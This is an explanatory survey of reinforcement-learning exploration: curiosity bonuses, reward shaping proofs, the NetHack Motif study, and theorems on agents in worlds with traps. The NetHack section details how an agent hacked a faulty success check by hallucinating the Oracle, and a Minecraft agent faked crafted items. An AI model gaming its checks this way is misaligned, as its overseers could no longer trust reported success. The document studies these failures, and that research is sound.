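Separate policies can also slow exploration. In a maze whose V-shaped walls made it hard to leave a room, Zhang and colleagues compared separate policies with a combined reward for three bonuses. Their own bonus rewards steps that greatly change where the agent is likely to go next, such as a step through a doorway. With that bonus, separate policies solved the maze in all three runs and the combined reward did not. With Pathak and colleagues' prediction-error bonus, the combined reward succeeded once and separate policies never did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the task policy acts at random until it finds a reward,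 which wastes half of the agent's time unless the exploring policy has left the agent somewhere useful.

### A limit on lost task reward

Chen and colleagues keep the combined reward but limit what the bonus may cost. As in the block-stacking case, their method puts more weight on the task whenever the curious policy earns less task reward than a second policy trained on the task alone. The underlying idea is a constraint. If $J_{\text{task}}(\pi)$ is the task reward that a policy $\pi$ collects and $J_{\text{both}}(\pi)$ is its combined reward, the aim is

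$$\max_\pi J_{\text{both}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{task}}(\pi')$$

The agent may seek novelty only if it still collects as much task reward as the best possible policy. The method enforces this by multiplying the task reward by $1+\alpha$ and adjusting $\alpha$ during training. For the arm whose first drop earns 0.2, the drops stop once $\alpha$ reaches 3, because a one-step delay then reduces the scaled task reward by $0.05 \times 4 = 0.2$.

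The constraint depends on the best possible task reward, which nobody knows during training, so the method uses the second policy as a substitute. To save data, each policy also learns from the other's games, on the assumption that the two behave similarly. An agent with the copying bonus did much worse than one without it on the Atari game James Bond, but much better on Montezuma's Revenge. Chen and colleagues' method matched the better agent on both games.

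The constraint probably would not stop the agent from dancing with skulls if the agent first collects every point that the second policy can get. Dancing afterwards loses no points, so the constraint still holds and $\alpha$ need not rise. The same applies to a chipped block or a broken vase, because the constraint measures only task reward.

### Why shaping terms cancel

Potential-based shaping changes the form of the extra reward so that it cannot change the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the basic result in 1999. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the task reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

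$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over three steps, the discounted sum of these amounts is

$$(\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + \gamma(\gamma\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \gamma^2(\gamma\Phi_3 - \Phi_2) = \gamma^3\Phi_3 - \Phi_0$$

The terms for the states in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over $N$ steps the sum is $\gamma^N\Phi_N - \Phi_0$. If the task goes on forever and the potentials stay within fixed limits, $\gamma^N\Phi_N$ shrinks to zero. The value of any policy $\pi$ from the starting state $s_0$ is then

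$$V_{\text{shaped}}^{\pi}(s_0) = V_{\text{task}}^{\pi}(s_0) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The last term is the same for every policy because the agent does not choose where it starts. Subtracting it from every policy's value therefore cannot change which policy has the highest value. The same argument applies from any later state, so the best action in each state also stays the same.

If the episode ends after $N$ steps, the term $\gamma^N\Phi_N$ remains, so the agent could aim for a final state with a high potential. The usual fix is to set the potential to zero at the end of the episode.

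The robot arm with a block in its gripper shows how this works. Let the potential of that state be $\Phi$, and let the discount factor be 0.95 as before. After a drop, the block is back in the gripper, so the shaping reward for a drop is $0.95\Phi - \Phi = -0.05\Phi$. Placing the block ends the episode and earns $1 - \Phi$. Dropping it once and then placing it is worth

$$-0.05\Phi + 0.95(1-\Phi) = 0.95 - \Phi$$

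Both plans lose exactly $\Phi$, so placing the block at once stays ahead by 0.05 whatever potential the designer picks.

If the extra reward is not potential-based, an agent can collect it repeatedly by going in circles. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes a simulated bicycle from 1998 that received a reward for moving towards a goal and rode in small circles. It gained reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost none when it turned away. With a potential that rises near the goal, the bicycle would have lost reward as it moved away.

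Ordinary curiosity bonuses lack this property because they depend on the agent's history as well as its state. Every drop leaves the arm in the same state, but the first earns a bonus of 0.2, the second 0.14 and the fourth 0.1. A potential based on the state alone can't produce these shrinking amounts, because it gives $-0.05\Phi$ every time. A policy that drops the block more often therefore collects more bonus, and nothing later cancels the difference.

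Any bonus can be written in the required form. Let $U_t$ be the discounted total of all bonuses from step $t$ onwards. Then the bonus at step $t$ is $U_t - \gamma U_{t+1}$, which is a shaping term with $\Phi_t = -U_t$. But the proof requires that the agent cannot influence the term left over at the start. Here that term is $U_0$, the discounted total bonus for the whole episode, which depends on the agent's actions.

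### Paying the bonus back

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* solves this by paying the bonuses normally and taking them all back at the last step. If $F_n$ is the bonus at step $n$ and the episode has $N$ steps, the last reward includes the charge

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n+1-N} F_n$$

Dividing by powers of $\gamma$ offsets the discounting over the delay. In the block-stacking case, 15 drops earned bonuses worth 1.00 when discounted to the start of the episode. When the arm placed the block, the correction would subtract $1.00/0.95^{15} \approx 2.16$ from its reward. Discounted to the start, that deduction is also worth 1.00, so it would cancel the bonuses. Only the delayed task reward would remain, worth 0.46, which is less than the 1 the arm would get by stacking at once.

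The proof assumes that every episode ends. If the arm's episode ends only when it places the block, an arm that never places it would keep its bonuses. Its endless drops would earn about 1.34 in bonuses, more than the 1 for stacking. A time limit would prevent this, and so would taking back each bonus after a fixed number of steps. The paper includes the latter method in a broader family called generalized reward matching. The proof also requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's future actions, which holds for count bonuses and copying errors but not for most rewards for control over the future.

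The delayed penalty cancels out the bonus, so the method relies on the agent learning about the penalty slowly. The agent first follows the bonus towards unfamiliar states and only later connects those states with the penalty.

Forbes and colleagues tested several delays before taking back each bonus, on a grid where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In the two settings where the bonus was most likely to make stalling worthwhile, the agent with an ordinary count bonus took about 61 steps per episode. When they took back each bonus after ten steps, the agent needed 37 or 38. Without any bonus, it ran out of time in almost every episode.

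Taking back the whole bonus at the end of an episode worked less well, at about 51 steps, and only after the researchers subtracted the average bonus from each bonus given. Without that adjustment, the agent did as badly as with no bonus. The goal lies near the end of an episode, so a large deduction there can teach the agent that states near the goal are bad.

Lidayan and colleagues used potentials that depend on the agent's experience. They demonstrated their version in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car has to get out of a valley.

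### Limits of the guarantee

The proof establishes which policy is best, but an agent may never find it. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tested generalized reward matching on each of their three intrinsic rewards. The table shows the divergence from the agent without a bonus, before and after the correction.

| Intrinsic reward | Key and door | Empty map | Four rooms | Two doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
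| Count bonus | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
| Random choices | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.55 |
| Prediction error | 0.31 → 0.49 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

The correction brought behaviour closer to that of the agent without a bonus in only five of the twelve cases. It helped most with the reward for random choices on the map with two doors, where the corrected agent learned to open both, though it moved erratically. On the larger map with a key and a door, the corrected count bonus succeeded in six of ten runs and the ordinary one in four. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that agents with limited training can learn different policies even when the best policy is the same. Some of the differences were improvements, since the agent without a bonus had not always found the best route either.

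The correction can also remove too much of the bonus's intended benefit. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested three methods on Montezuma's Revenge with the copying bonus. Two took the bonus back during the episode or at its end, and the third reduced it to zero over training. All three preserve the best policy in theory, but none did better than the ordinary bonus.

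Their alternative, ADOPS, changes the bonus only when it would reverse a preference. The agent estimates separately how much task reward and how much bonus each action will lead to. If the bonus would make a worse action look better than the best one for the task, the program lowers the bonus just enough to restore the order. If the bonus would make one of the best actions look worse, the program raises it. Otherwise the program leaves the bonus alone, so an agent can still earn more bonus for some actions than for others.

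ADOPS outperformed the ordinary bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and does not require episodes to end. Its exact rule uses the values of the best policy, which the agent does not know, so in practice ADOPS uses the agent's current estimates. Those estimates may be poor early in training, when exploration matters most.

None of these guarantees limits what an agent breaks while it learns, and all of them take the task reward as given. If the best policy for carrying a box breaks the vase in its path, shaping preserves that policy.

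## NetHack: two rewards that go wrong only together

The policy that reward shaping preserves can be one that cheats. In the dungeon game NetHack, an added reward that seemed harmless by itself gave an agent the skills to find a way to cheat.

NetHack is a 1987 game in which the player goes down through about fifty levels of monsters and traps, fetches an amulet from the bottom and carries it back to the surface. The game builds a new dungeon each time and draws it with text characters. Researchers turned it into a test for learning agents in 2020 and, because winning is so hard, defined several smaller tasks. One is to reach the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere around the fifth to ninth level. According to *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), the agent has to go down several staircases and often search each level exhaustively. It receives a reward only when it reaches the Oracle.

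### A reward built from messages

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, wanted an extra reward that would reflect common sense about the game. NetHack prints a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "It's solid stone." Their method, Motif, turns these messages into a reward in three phases:

1. The researchers collected messages from games that other agents had played and formed 500,000 pairs. Llama 2, a language model, compared the two messages in each pair and chose the one that suggested more progress, or neither.
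2. A neural network learned to give each message $m$ a score $r(m)$ that fits these choices.
3. A new agent learned to play by reinforcement learning, with the scores as an intrinsic reward, either alone or added to the task reward.

In the second phase, the network's scores determine the probability that the language model will choose message $a$ over message $b$:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

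If the door message scores 2 points more than the one about solid stone, this probability is 88%.

The agent does not receive the raw score. The program ignores messages in the lower half of the scores and divides the rest by the cube of $N$, the number of times the message has appeared in the current game:

$$r_{\text{message}} = \frac{r(m)}{N^3}$$

The second time the agent kills a newt, the reward for the message is an eighth of what it was the first time, and the third time it is a twenty-seventh. The message reward is therefore partly a curiosity bonus, since it is given mainly for events that are new in that game, but only if the language model associates them with progress.

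The message scores and the division by $N^3$ both seem to matter. Without the division, an agent playing for points got stuck in endless loops, trying to use objects that its controls did not let it use. When every message had the same score, so that only novelty counted, the agent made no meaningful progress towards the Oracle. Random network distillation and two other novelty bonuses did no better.

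### What the agent did under each reward

The researchers trained agents on the Oracle task and on a task where the reward was the game's own score. The table compares the results.

| Reward during training | Playing for score | Looking for the Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | Rushes down the dungeon; lowest score | Never succeeds |
| Message reward alone | Survives longest, kills more monsters; higher score | Never succeeds |
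| Both | Goes down with better fighting skills; highest score | Meets the success condition in about 30% of games |

The message reward also made the agent less likely to kill its pet, which accompanies the player from the start. An agent trained on the score killed the pet in 99.4% of games, because this earns points and stops the pet from taking kills from the player. An agent trained on the message reward alone killed it in 33.4% of games, though this rate varied widely between runs.

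Two facts help explain why an agent trained without the score beat one trained on it. The instructions to the language model mentioned the score and named killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs as ways to raise it. The score is also a poor measure of progress. ICLR's *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* points out that new monsters appear endlessly on every level, so an agent can keep earning points on the easy levels without getting closer to winning.

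No earlier method had made progress on the Oracle task without human demonstrations, so the 30% result (40% in *AI Finds A Way*) looked like a breakthrough. But when the researchers watched the agent play, they saw that it almost never left the first level.

### Hallucinating the Oracle

The agent had learned to get the reward without going anywhere near the Oracle:

1. It survived on the first level, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, one of the game's hundreds of kinds of monster.
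2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which is a hallucinogen. While a character hallucinates, the game draws each monster as a randomly chosen one.
3. It found another monster and stood next to it without attacking.
4. The monster's appearance kept changing until the game happened to draw it as the Oracle.

The program that gives the task reward checks only whether the Oracle's symbol is next to the agent, so it counted this as success. D'Oro's *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* calls this wireheading, which means tampering with the signal that a reward depends on instead of achieving what the signal is supposed to measure.

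One reader of D'Oro's post doubted that the trick could work so often. With about 385 kinds of monster, a character would have to stand beside one for around 137 turns to have a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle, and a beginner's character would not live that long. The reader wondered whether the check accepted any monster shown as "@", the Oracle's symbol, which about 80 monsters share. In that case, the agent could have stood next to a shopkeeper on the second or third level.

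One of *Motif*'s co-lead authors investigated and replied that the check does require the Oracle specifically. But pressing "Enter" changes the hallucinated appearances without using a turn, so the neighbouring monster cannot attack. If all 385 kinds of monster are equally likely to appear, a thousand presses give about a 93% chance of seeing the Oracle. The trick therefore relied on both a quirk of the game's controls and the faulty check.

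The language model did not suggest the trick, since it only compared messages before the agent's training began. But it gave high scores to some of the steps. The highest-scoring messages include several about killing monsters and some prompts about whether to eat a corpse. These scores may have led the agent to eat corpses often enough to discover what a yellow mold does, although Klissarov and colleagues did not test this.

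Once the agent had succeeded a few times, the task reward strongly reinforced the trick. The researchers multiplied the reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle by 10, and the message reward by 0.1. A message two standard deviations above the average earns 0.2 on its first appearance, so one hallucinated Oracle earns as much as 2,500 such messages.

The hallucination was a side effect of greater competence in the sense that the agent had to survive, fight, eat and sometimes hold back from fighting to reach it. The task reward alone never taught it any of these general skills. This is a looser use of "side effect" than in the broken vase example, because the agent damaged nothing and its reward counted exactly what it did.

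### A different prompt

The researchers also reworded the prompt they gave the language model, keeping nearly the same meaning. They replaced "descriptions" with "messages", asked for the obvious effect of each message, and told the model to comment on uncertainty. An agent trained with the resulting message reward and the same task reward went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle.

Rewording made no significant difference when the agent played for score. There are many ways to earn points, so a small change in the message reward hardly affects the total. On the Oracle task, success is so rare that the first method the agent discovers may determine what it learns. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has traced how the rewording changed the agent's behaviour. D'Oro concludes that engineers could hardly predict whether such a system will behave as intended.

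### Is the combination to blame?

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". They use the term for cases where an agent behaves as its designer wants when it optimises each of several rewards alone, but not when it optimises them in combination. D'Oro suspects chatbots may have the same problem, because their training often combines several rewards that can conflict.

A simpler explanation is that the task reward was faulty all along and nobody noticed until an agent was capable enough to exploit it. The flipped Lego brick was a similar case, except that the arm could flip the brick without a bonus. On this view, the task reward never led to aligned behaviour by itself. The agent trained on it alone learned nothing and never collected the reward, so its behaviour could not show whether the reward was sound.

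The four training runs proposed for the chipped block can help decide between these explanations. Under the original check, the agent failed when it had no message reward, and it hallucinated when the reward was added. The researchers then corrected the check so that success counted only while the agent was not hallucinating. With the message reward, the agent still found the Oracle under the corrected check, though less often than it had satisfied the original one. Without the message reward, it would presumably fail again, since it never satisfied even the original check, which was less strict.

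So the misbehaviour appeared only when the message reward and the faulty check were both present, as the term "composition" suggests. Removing the message reward or correcting the check stops the hallucinating, but only correcting the check leaves an agent that can sometimes do the task. This is strong evidence for the simpler explanation. The reworded prompt does not count against it, because a loophole can exist without every agent finding it.

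Earlier work had found the same pattern without combining rewards. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with faulty rewards and varied the agents' capability, for example by changing model size and training time. The more capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In some cases, their behaviour changed abruptly once capability passed a threshold. In NetHack, the message reward may have made the agent capable enough to pass a similar threshold.

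The dropping arm is a clearer example of composition because its task reward had no loophole to close. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy discuss a related fault, in which a reward mixes what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. The message reward is prone to this fault because the agent gets it for opening doors and killing monsters, which are useful mainly for getting further in the game. If this reward were weighted heavily enough, an agent might do these things instead of looking for the Oracle. The hallucinating agent, by contrast, went straight for the task reward.

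Still, the term describes a real problem for testing. A designer who trained a separate agent on each reward would have seen one agent learn nothing and the other play sensibly, and would not have discovered the loophole from either.

A more competent agent is sometimes less likely to cheat. *AI Finds A Way* describes agents in the building game Minecraft that first learned from videos of people playing. By closing a menu at the right moment, an agent could make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The item was useless, but the agent was still rewarded for it. An agent that had learned from a broad range of videos used this trick and never made the real tools it needed. Another agent, with extra training on the first few minutes of human games, when players make their basic tools, did not use the trick. An agent with a fake crafting table can't earn the later rewards that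 require a real one, so cheating lowers the total reward of an agent that could otherwise reach them. On the Oracle task, no rewards follow the hallucinated success, so the agent had no such reason to give up the trick.

### Later work on the method

Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, reran the original code with a newer language model, Llama 3.1. On the Oracle task, the task reward alone again failed and the combination again succeeded. In the original experiments, the largest version of Llama 2 had worked much more consistently on this task than the two smaller ones. With Llama 3.1, the 8-billion-parameter version did about as well as the 70-billion one. The researchers mention that agents can hack the task, but the success rates they report do not distinguish a visit to the Oracle from a hallucination.

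They also point out that Motif relied indirectly on a third reward, since its messages came from agents trained to raise the score. In their system, the language model judges messages from the agent's own games as the agent trains. This system did almost as well as Motif on the Oracle task and matched it on the others.

A much cruder reward also did well. It was based on how closely the words of a message resembled those of a sentence describing the goal, and it shrank when a message recurred within a game. Without that reduction, the agent had no success on any of three tasks. Reaching the Oracle condition apparently does not require a language model's judgement, but it may require some preference for new events within a game.

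*MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the task reward. A person describes five skills, such as exploring a level or finding the stairs down, and the agent learns each one from a separate message reward. A language model then writes a program that switches between the skills to carry out a new task. Because the agent never receives a reward for passing a success check, training cannot teach it to pass one without completing the task. The skill rewards could still have loopholes.

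### Harmless bonuses and hidden loopholes

Testing a curiosity bonus alone is not enough to show how an agent will behave once a task reward is added. The message reward by itself produced careful play, but the same skills let the agent reach the loophole once the task reward was added and rewarded its use. Agents trained with pure novelty bonuses failed the Oracle task, but this is no evidence that those bonuses are safer, because the agents never became good enough to cheat.

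Most remedies from the earlier cases would not help here. Retraining on the task reward after exploration would teach the new policy to hallucinate, because the recorded successes are hallucinations. A separate task policy would learn the trick from the exploring policy's experience. A limit on lost task reward would not prevent the trick, because the agent gives up no task reward. These methods protect the task reward from the bonus, but in NetHack the task reward itself needed correcting. The method appeared to work, judging by its success rate, and the researchers discovered the problem only by watching the successful games.

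## A theorem on explorers in a world with traps

When the NetHack agent dies, a new game begins, and a simulated robot arm gets its blocks back at the start of the next episode. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that get no restarts. They prove that, under one assumption about its world, an agent that explores enough to be sure of eventually acting well will end up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake.

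### A standard that forgives traps

At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. What happens next may depend on everything that has happened before. The only requirement is that the world is computable, which means that a computer program could calculate its probabilities. With the usual discounting, the value of a policy $\pi$ in a world $\nu$ after a history $h_t$ is

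$$V_\nu^\pi(h_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\right]$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. If $V_\nu^*$ is the value of the best policy, an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal when, in every computable world $\nu$,

$$V_\nu^*(h_t) - V_\nu^\pi(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

Both values start from the agent's present situation, which makes the standard very lenient about traps. A trap is a situation that the agent can't get out of. If every action in the trap earns 0, the best policy also earns 0 from there, so the trapped agent counts as optimal. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object to this standard because a robotic car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

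Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents that meet this standard or a weaker one, in which the gap only has to vanish on average over time. Two explore by choosing the actions they expect to change their beliefs most, which is a form of curiosity. The third, Thompson sampling, picks a world model at random, weighted by plausibility, and acts for a while as if that model were true. The theorem applies to Thompson sampling too, even though it has no curiosity bonus.

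### Why the agent has to try everything

The theorem rests on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. In the true world $\mu$, no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V_\mu^\pi(h_t) < 1 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

The agent may still receive the maximal reward infinitely often. For example, the assumption allows a reward of 1 on every second step and 0 in between.

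The proof first shows that the agent must try everything, again and again. For a single action, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some recognisable situation keeps recurring, but the agent tries a certain action there only five times in its whole life.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the true one until the sixth try, after which every reward is 1 forever. A program could compute this world, so the agent's guarantee has to hold there as well.
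3. The agent never makes the sixth try, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and acts the same way in both.
4. In the second world, the best policy would make the sixth try and have a value of 1. The agent's own value stays below 1 by the No Heaven Assumption, so the gap never closes and the guarantee fails.

The same argument works for any number of tries and any computable plan of finite length, so the agent must repeat each such plan infinitely often. If one of these plans has at least a chance $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving $N$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. With a risk of one in a thousand per attempt, the agent has less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 10,000 attempts.

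The agent can escape this only if the opportunities run out. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if, from some point on, it has no recognisable opportunity to bring about its own destruction with even a small fixed probability. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but they argue that an autopilot or a person would lose a great deal of ordinary ability if they lost every such opportunity.

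They leave "destroyed" undefined on purpose, because the theorem holds for any event. If the event is breaking the last vase in a house, an asymptotically optimal robot will either break the vase or lose every real opportunity to do so, for example because somebody locks it away. The conclusion is slightly weaker for agents that meet only the weaker standard: either the event happens or regular opportunities for it stop.

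### One irreversible button

A hypothetical button shows how the rate of exploration trades ruin against missed opportunities. Suppose an unmarked button on a robot's workbench either destroys the robot or gives it full reward forever, and only pressing it reveals which. From step 2 on, the robot presses it at step $t$ with probability $p_t$. The chance that it has not pressed the button by step $n$ is

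$$\prod_{t=2}^{n}(1-p_t)$$

With $p_t = 1/t$, this is $\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\cdots\frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{1}{n}$. With $p_t = 1/t^2$, it is $\frac{n+1}{2n}$, which approaches one half.

| Chance of pressing at step $t$ | Not pressed by step 10 | By step 100 | By step 1,000 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t$ | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| $1/t^2$ | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% | 50% |
| $1/t$, but the button works only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on | 33% | 29% | 29% | 29% |

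A robot that explores at rate $1/t$ is certain to press the button eventually, while one that explores at rate $1/t^2$ has probability 1/2 of never pressing it. The first robot is therefore certain to destroy itself if the button is deadly, and the second has probability 1/2 of missing the button forever if it is good. The robot can't tell the two cases apart beforehand, so any schedule that makes it more likely to avoid a deadly button also makes it more likely, by the same amount, to miss a good one. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

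The last row shows why even a rate of $1/t$ isn't enough for asymptotic optimality. In a computable world, the best opportunity may come up more and more rarely, and this robot would miss it 29% of the time. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about random exploration in general. However slowly the exploration rate falls, the agent may miss opportunities that are rarer still.

### Giving up the guarantee

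The theorem applies only to agents that are guaranteed to become optimal eventually in all computable worlds. Practical agents with curiosity bonuses have no such guarantee. For example, the arm in the block-stacking case stops after 15 drops, although a sixteenth might in principle lead to a very large reward. The theorem also puts no limit on when the destruction happens, so it might come long after the period that a designer cares about.

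The theorem need not apply to an agent that explores only when it expects to gain from exploring. The standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable world by its prior plausibility and maximises expected reward. Cohen and colleagues illustrate its behaviour with a simplified version with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 at first but might give 1 every time from some unknown step onward. The agent initially assigns this possibility a probability of one half, and its discount factor is 0.9.

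At the very start, trying the uncertain action once has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever pay falls to about 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455$$

which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. This is instrumental curiosity, and its cost is that the agent may miss a reward that was there all along. Cohen and colleagues consider such behaviour reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly, and never tested it, although he might have been missing out on a great deal.

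Nobody can compute AIXI, and its caution depends on its prior. If AIXI started out confident that the deadly button was harmless, it would press the button. The other replies to the theorem are attempts to base caution on something more dependable than AIXI's prior.

### Learning from a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose their own agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, the more Mentee expects to learn from letting the mentor act for a while, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it maximises expected reward according to its current beliefs. Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over falls to zero. In the long run, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position.

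They tested an approximation of Mentee in a grid of 100 squares, where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and all three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps.

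The guarantee covers only exploration. Mentee may still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it wrongly generalises from what it has seen. Mentee also needs a mentor who can be trusted to avoid disaster, and the proof puts no limit on how long Mentee takes to perform as well as the mentor.

Plaut and colleagues obtain explicit bounds by also assuming that an action that is safe in one state is probably safe in a nearby one. Their agent asks for help whenever it considers an action that the mentor has never shown it in a sufficiently similar state. As the number of steps grows, the agent's average loss of reward compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help.

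The main cost is how often the agent has to ask when its situation has many relevant features. If a state has $n$ dimensions, the number of questions in $T$ steps grows roughly as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

Ignoring constant factors, the agent would need to ask about 32,000 questions over a million steps in one dimension, and over 530,000 in ten. A camera image has many thousands of dimensions, so the agent would need a much more compact way of judging similarity. With one, a mentor for a block-stacking arm might have to demonstrate only one gentle placement for each kind of block.

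### Pessimism about the unknown

An agent can also treat anything unprecedented as a probable disaster. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that ranks its world models by plausibility and keeps just enough of the top ones to cover a fraction $p$ of its belief, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among those models.

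The safety proof is a mirror image of the earlier one. For any event that has never happened, imagine a world identical to the true one until the event occurs, after which every reward is 0 forever. The agent's experience can't rule this world out while the event has not happened. If $p$ is close enough to 1, the imagined world is among those that the agent considers, so causing the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent does something else or asks its mentor. The probability that it never causes the event for the first time by itself is at least

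$$1 - \frac{1-p}{c\,w}$$

Here $w$ is the prior plausibility of the true world, and $c$ is the plausibility of the imagined world relative to the true one. The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even know about it, but the event must be simple enough for the agent's models to represent. If $w$ is 0.001 and $c$ is 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires $p$ to be 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act for a while at first can greatly raise $w$ and so relax this requirement.

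But the proof applies to good events as well as bad ones. A sufficiently pessimistic arm would probably not build the first tower on its bench either, unless the mentor had built one. It can still outperform the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5 by tossing a fair coin, and the agent learns to favour the better action. The method also requires far too much computation to use except with very simple models.

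In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) replace the mentor with a policy that works in familiar situations and the option of doing nothing, which always earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 but may lose any amount. They prove that an agent that always acts on its first step, however strange the situation, can have an infinite expected loss compared with the best choices. Most standard algorithms for such problems start by trying every option once.

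Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and stops acting in any part of it where the evidence shows that acting is harmful. This works if the reward can't change too sharply between similar situations. They also prove that if every situation the agent meets is far from any familiar one, as with the unmarked button, no algorithm can both avoid disaster and learn whether acting is worthwhile.

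### Penalties for irreversible change

Penalties for impact leave the agent free to explore but charge it for what it can't put back. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the present state $s$ with a baseline state $s'$, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had just done nothing. If $R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$, from 0 for impossible to 1, the penalty is

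$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{S}}\max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

This is the average loss of reachability over all states in the set $\mathcal{S}$. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus $w\,d$, where the weight $w$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the block-stacking case, each drop had a 1% chance of chipping the block. Suppose half of all states contain an intact block and half a chipped one. A chip makes the first half unreachable, so $d = 0.5$, and the expected penalty for one drop is $0.005w$. The first drop's bonus exceeds the loss from the delay by 0.15, so $w$ has to exceed 30 to prevent that drop. The designer doesn't need to list chips as a kind of damage, but the state description has to record each chip separately. Otherwise the arm keeps dropping a damaged block, as it did when only the first chip was penalized.

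The penalty's baseline matters as much as its weight. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, since eating is irreversible. When they used a world where the agent had never acted, it earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt, then put the vase back to be broken. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems. But doing nothing can also cause harm. If a gripper opens by itself when idle, dropping the block is the baseline and carries no penalty.

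Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals, a method called attainable utility preservation. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward that the agent could collect for goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, the reward becomes

$$r_{\text{task}}(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

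The extra goals can be random. In small grid worlds, as few as five kept the agent from pushing a crate into a corner, because a large irreversible change makes most goals harder to reach.

This penalty can backfire when applied to the dropping arm. Ending the episode makes every other goal unattainable, so placing the block earns only $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in the experiments, stacking is worth 0.33, and delaying it by a step lowers its value by less than 0.02. If a chip halves what the arm could achieve for other goals, the risk of chipping adds only about 0.003 to the loss from each drop. As long as the block stays intact, the arm would drop it about 100 times instead of 15. With $\lambda$ above 1, it would never stack. The designer could avoid this by letting the episode continue after the block is in place.

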